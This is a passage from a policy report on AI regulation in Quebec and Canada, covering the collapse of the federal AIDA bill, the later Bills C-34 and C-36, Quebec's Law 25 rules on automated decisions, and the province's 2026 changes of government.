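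The group also recorded an objection from the legal scholar Teresa Scassa that regulating by risk can make serious harms such as algorithmic bias seem normal by weighing them against economic benefits. A list of banned uses partly answers this objection, because no economic benefit can justify a use on the list. But regulators would still have to decide how much bias to tolerate in the high-risk tier.

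The tiers also fit foundation models badly. These are large models, such as GPT-3, that developers can adapt to many tasks, so they have no single use to classify. The group gave three further reasons to treat them separately:

- Their errors can spread to every product built on them.
- Widespread use could lead many people or companies to act in the same way at once, for example in financial markets.
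- They can develop abilities that their designers did not foresee.

Both reports therefore made an exception to the principle of regulating uses rather than technology. They said little about what this would require, other than that users be told when they were dealing with generative AI. By the end of November 2023, the federal amendments were much more specific.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy compared a Quebec AI regulator to the national supervisory authorities that the European law would require. Spain had created a new agency in August 2023, and France was considering giving the job to its existing privacy regulator. Quebec faced the same choice between a new body and an existing one. The comparison is imperfect because Quebec's regulator would enforce a provincial law alongside a federal regulator with its own law, while the Spanish and French authorities would enforce a law common to the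 whole EU.

| | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Quebec proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies and individuals that supply or operate AI in international or interprovincial trade; federal institutions exempt | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU; personal, non-professional use exempt | Public bodies, companies and individuals |
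| Risk classes | Seven classes of high-impact use | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, and the rest | Four tiers close to the EU's |
| General-purpose models | Assessment, risk reduction, tests and detectable output | Documentation and copyright duties; more for models with "systemic risk" | Special treatment, mostly undefined |
| Regulator | Commissioner investigates; minister issues the main orders | European Commission for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for the rest | Independent authority coordinating existing regulators |
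| Sanctions | As tabled, up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breach of duties; up to C$25 million or 5%, or prison, for the gravest offences | Up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for banned uses; up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Fines adjusted to company size, and orders to withdraw systems or destroy models; no amounts set |

The EU Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

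The delay is also a warning for the Conseil's plan, because companies cannot benefit from a presumption of conformity until the standards exist.

### The Montreal Declaration and international standards

The Conseil looked first to Quebec for the law's principles. Experts and members of the public developed the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. Its ten principles include well-being, privacy, equity and democratic participation. The working group wanted the framework law to draw on them and add digital sovereignty, environmental sustainability and the protection of human rights.

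The Declaration's main weakness is that its principles are hard to apply. An employer cannot learn from "equity", for example, how to test hiring software. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledged the problem and pointed to a draft code of ethics in which researchers and professional orders had turned the principles into rules for health professionals.

Technical standards are more specific. By late 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission had published 16 standards relevant to AI and were preparing 25 more. But large companies have the most time and money to spend on writing standards, and human rights are not the standards bodies' main concern. The working group therefore wanted standards to support the law rather than replace it, and any legally required standard to be free of charge.

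The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's separate working group on international governance wanted Quebec to help shape these rules. According to *Le rôle du Québec dans l'encadrement international de l'IA*, the group recommended choosing a few bodies, such as UNESCO and ISO, and paying for Quebecers to take part in their work. Few Quebec companies could afford to send staff to ISO. Members also wanted practical tools for companies that did not know how to apply the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They thought the Montreal Declaration's benefits for Quebec were fading as other governments and organisations produced their own rules. They also thought Quebec's influence abroad would depend on working with Ottawa and the other provinces.

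## What changed when the federal bill died

On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the Governor General agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session and kills government bills that have not passed. It ended Bill C-27, which was in clause-by-clause study, the stage at which a committee votes on each section of a bill and any amendments.

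C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued, although some later accounts, including MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, wrongly say it died when Parliament dissolved. The difference mattered because after a prorogation the House of Commons can vote to revive a bill at the stage it had reached. But the new Liberal leader, Mark Carney, called an election, and Parliament dissolved on 23 March, the day before the House was due to return. As Baker McKenzie (2025) explained during the campaign, the next government would then have to reintroduce AIDA or write a new law. The Liberals won the election on 28 April and did neither.

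### Why the bill had stalled

Blair Attard-Frost, who studied AI governance at the University of Toronto, blamed AIDA's failure on the way the government had written it. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), government records show that officials developed the bill mostly in private with selected industry representatives. Unions, artists' groups and human rights organisations commented later, in committee, where many called the bill inadequate. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations during drafting.

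AIDA's critics were able to make their case to the committee, which heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs. But they had to comment on a finished text, and halfway through the study the minister proposed to rewrite it. The Conseil had consulted people before anyone drafted a law. That avoided the federal government's mistake, but it also meant that participants never had to agree on the wording of a definition or a penalty.

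A second explanation is that the government had put AI and privacy in the same bill. Gowling WLG (2025), a law firm that followed the clause-by-clause study from its start in April 2024, describes disputes over the wording of a right to privacy, the definitions of terms such as "minor" and "sensitive information", and the proposed privacy tribunal. The tribunal divided the committee most, with opposition parties fearing that it would slow enforcement and weaken the privacy commissioner. Members discussed separating the AI and privacy parts but could not agree to.

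All of these disputes concerned the privacy half of the bill. The Liberals had no majority and didn't get the opposition party's support they needed to move past the disputes. When Parliament was prorogued, the committee had not met on C-27 for more than three months.

The deadlock over privacy therefore explains the timing better than AIDA's quality does. The thin consultation probably mattered too, by leaving AIDA with few defenders outside the government who might have pressed the parties to split the bill and save AIDA.

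### The Quebec arguments without AIDA

The Conseil had argued that Quebec should fill the gaps AIDA would leave. Without AIDA, the gap was much larger. A company selling hiring software across provincial borders, for example, no longer faced the prospect of a federal duty to check it for bias. But Quebecers lost no existing protection, because AIDA had never been in force and its regulations were still years away.

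The main advantage of a Quebec law over AIDA was supposed to be that it would cover public bodies and individuals. After AIDA died in January 2025, private companies had no general AI law either, and Quebec could fill only part of that gap. It could regulate a California developer's business in Quebec, much as its privacy regulator had done with Clearview AI, but not the same developer's sales to Ontario.

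The objection that a Quebec law would duplicate AIDA no longer applied, but companies still had reason to worry about rules that differed between provinces. In November 2024, Ontario passed a statute allowing it to regulate public bodies' use of AI. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees have had to disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. A small company selling hiring software in both Quebec and Ontario might have to adapt its product and paperwork to each province's rules, with no federal minimum to build on.

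Harmonisation became simpler in one respect, because the federal and international rules that the Conseil did not want Quebec to contradict had differed from each other. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, AIDA was "radically out of step" with other countries in treating general-purpose generative AI as automatically high-risk. A Quebec law that followed AIDA on this point would have diverged from the EU Act. With AIDA gone, Quebec could take the EU Act and international standards as its reference, but companies would have no guarantee that a future federal law would resemble Quebec's.

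The death of C-27 did not change Quebec's power to legislate, which comes from the Constitution. Without a federal AI statute, a Quebec AI law could conflict only with existing federal laws in areas such as privacy and banking.

According to the Mondaq commentary, Ottawa was in the weaker constitutional position. The commentary cited the Supreme Court's 2023 opinion against much of the federal *Impact Assessment Act* and expressed doubt that Parliament could regulate a professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university. It suggested that governments write a joint scheme through a body such as the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for the provinces and Ottawa to adopt. A joint scheme would address the patchwork problem most directly and leave Quebec's powers intact. But each government would still have to pass the text, and the laws would be less uniform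 if Quebec went further than the others.

### What Ottawa did next

The federal government first turned to its own use of AI. In March 2025 it launched a strategy to "align and accelerate" adoption in the public service, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent developments on AI in federal government institutions* (2025). In May, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. In June, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he wanted the economy to benefit from AI. He also doubted that Canada could achieve much by constraining AI on its own while the United States and China showed little interest in doing so.

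Some lawyers also had doubts about a second AIDA. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer quoted in Gowling WLG's *What's next for AI regulation in Canada?*, questioned whether a law of general application was the best approach and pointed to existing laws and self-regulation. The case for waiting to pass a new law is strongest where an existing one covers the harm, as human rights law does when an employer discriminates. It is weaker where the victim cannot find out that software caused the harm, a problem AIDA's duties were meant to reduce.

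Solomon held a 30-day public consultation on a new national strategy in October 2025, alongside a task force of experts. Civil society groups objected that the consultation was too short, a complaint similar to the one they had made about AIDA.

The strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026 and contains no plan for a comprehensive AI law. In *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (Droit-inc, 2026), four lawyers at the firm Miller Thomson thought AIDA unlikely to return under the strategy. They judged it closer to the American approach of sector-specific standards and targeted measures for high-risk areas than to the EU's general law. They also warned that companies waiting for regulatory certainty before investing in AI governance would have to wait longer.

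The government introduced two bills within eleven days of the strategy.

| | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Main statutes it would create | Digital Safety Act; Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act | Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act |
| Who would have duties | Operators of regulated chatbots, social media platforms and other online services | Companies that handle personal information |
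| Main relevance to AI | Duty of care for major chatbots | Rights concerning automated decisions |
| Progress | In committee in early December 2026, with amendments to follow in the new year | Awaiting second-reading debate in July 2026; still pending when Parliament returned in September |

#### Chatbots and online services

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the closer of the two to an AI safety law. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill partly on the grounds that chatbots can reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations. Operators would have to reduce the risk of chatbots spreading harmful content and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, such as a teenager telling a chatbot that she plans to hurt herself.

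The bill's best-known measure would require large social media platforms to bar users under 16 until a new Digital Safety Commission approved their safety plans. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out that the ban could start before the commission was ready to approve any plans. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the Commons heritage committee to delay the ban until the commission was ready.

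C-34 also leaves much to future regulations, a weakness that the Conseil's working group had found in AIDA. The law firm BDP notes in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* that the range of services the bill covers will depend largely on these regulations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts dozens of important questions that the bill leaves to them. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), he reports that one member of Parliament defended this by saying that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages, a claim Geist found implausible. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, was more favourable, but he told La Presse Canadienne, in L'Écho de Laval's *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA*, that the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the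 government filled in the details.

The Liberals now have a majority, so the opposition cannot block C-34 in committee as it could block C-27 in 2024. Public testimony was almost over by 5 December.

#### Privacy

Bill C-36 revives the privacy half of C-27 but, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms, contains no equivalent of AIDA. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, which the opposition had wanted in C-27, and give people rights concerning automated decisions. Fines could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, rather than the privacy commissioner, would enforce the law. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the protections are expected to start in about 2030, based on an estimate by Geist.

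Even if both pass, C-34 and C-36 would not replace AIDA. C-34 would not apply to hiring software, for example, because such software is neither a chatbot nor an online platform of the kind the bill targets. C-36 would do little for most job applicants if it kept the limits of the current federal privacy law, which covers employment only in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. Neither bill has a general duty like AIDA's to identify and reduce biased output in high-impact systems. They overlap with AIDA mainly on social media and chatbots, since the 2023 amendments to AIDA would have covered content ranking and general-purpose models.

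The two bills again raise the question of whether Quebec and federal rules would duplicate each other, though on a smaller scale. A provincial framework law with its own safety duties for chatbots could overlap with C-34. Quebec regulated automated decisions first, so a company that already complies with its rule may find the federal one familiar.

### What Quebec did with the recommendations

Quebec, like Ottawa, started with its own administration. In 2024 the government required public bodies to declare their AI projects, a step towards the public register it had announced in February. The Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs also issued ten principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies, including fairness, security, transparency and the ability to explain results. It also published a guide to good practice with generative AI.

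These measures address part of the gap that the Conseil had identified in AIDA. A Montreal hospital would have to declare a project that used AI to rank emergency patients, so the government would at least know about it. But a declaration does not show that the software works equally well for French-speaking and English-speaking patients, and principles give a patient no obvious way to challenge the result. The Conseil had also wanted an independent authority, but a ministry was overseeing the rest of the government.

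#### Automated decisions

Quebec's most important AI rule for private companies is older than *Prêt pour l'IA*. Law 25, the province's privacy reform, has since September 2023 covered decisions that a company makes about a person using personal information and automated processing alone. The company must tell the person about the automation no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose:

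- the personal information it used
- the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it
- the person's right to have the information corrected

The person must also have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of global revenue for breaches, and courts can impose larger fines for offences under the Act. Public bodies must follow a similar rule when they make such decisions.

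If an insurer's software refuses a woman in Trois-Rivières a policy because it has recorded the wrong address, Quebec's Law 25 lets her learn that the address mattered, correct it and ask an employee to reconsider. AIDA would have given individuals no comparable right. But Law 25's rule applies to individual decisions after the harm has occurred, and it does not require the insurer to test whether the software treats whole neighbourhoods unfairly. AIDA's duties would have complemented that rule, so when the federal bill died, Quebec was left with a right to an explanation but no general duty to test.

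#### The financial regulator

In July 2025 Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, went further within its own sector by publishing a draft AI guideline for consultation. The draft is addressed to the insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and other deposit-taking institutions that the regulator supervises. An institution would rate the risk of each AI system and match its controls to that rating. Its board and senior managers would be accountable for the results.

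This resembles the Conseil's plan on a small scale, because a regulator is matching duties to risk in a field it already understands. It also shows why the Conseil wanted a coordinator. Banks answer to a federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, whose own guideline on the risks of models, including AI, takes effect in May 2027. A Quebec insurer and a bank could therefore use the same credit or fraud software under different guidelines. Employers and landlords have no equivalent regulator to write guidelines for them.

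#### The framework law and the 2026 changes of government

The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), one of Quebec's main union federations, responded to the Conseil's report by calling for a framework law to be passed quickly. But the framework law, the independent authority and the steering committee due in spring 2024 all appear to have remained proposals. The measures the government and regulators did take relied on powers they already had.

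AIDA's death should have made the CSN's request more urgent, since Quebec could no longer expect a federal law to protect workers from badly designed hiring or monitoring software. Quebec also could no longer justify delay by waiting for the federal text. But the competitive argument for waiting became stronger. Once Ottawa had chosen lighter regulation, a Quebec law would have stood out more, and companies could have compared Quebec with the other provinces, which had no general AI law.

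Quebec then changed government twice in 2026. François Legault resigned as premier on 15 April, and Christine Fréchette replaced him. She had become economy minister in September 2024, heading the ministry that had commissioned the Conseil's reflection. The change came with a prorogation, but the National Assembly's rules make it easier to continue earlier bills than Ottawa's practice does. When the new session opened on 5 May, members continued studying several bills from earlier sessions (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026, in *Coups d'œil parlementaires*). A framework bill could have survived this change of premier, but none was before the Assembly.

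The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, took office after the October election. Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon named Anne Nguyen minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs on 21 October. He had praised her expertise in AI during the campaign, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the government began dismantling the ministry that had written the AI principles for public bodies, Boudreau reported in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2026).

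Because of the reorganisation, Nguyen must decide early who will take over the oversight of public bodies' AI projects. She could move the work to another ministry or create the independent authority that the Conseil recommended. A government seeking Quebec's independence has little political reason to wait for Ottawa, but it would still have to persuade Quebec companies that a separate AI law was worth the cost.
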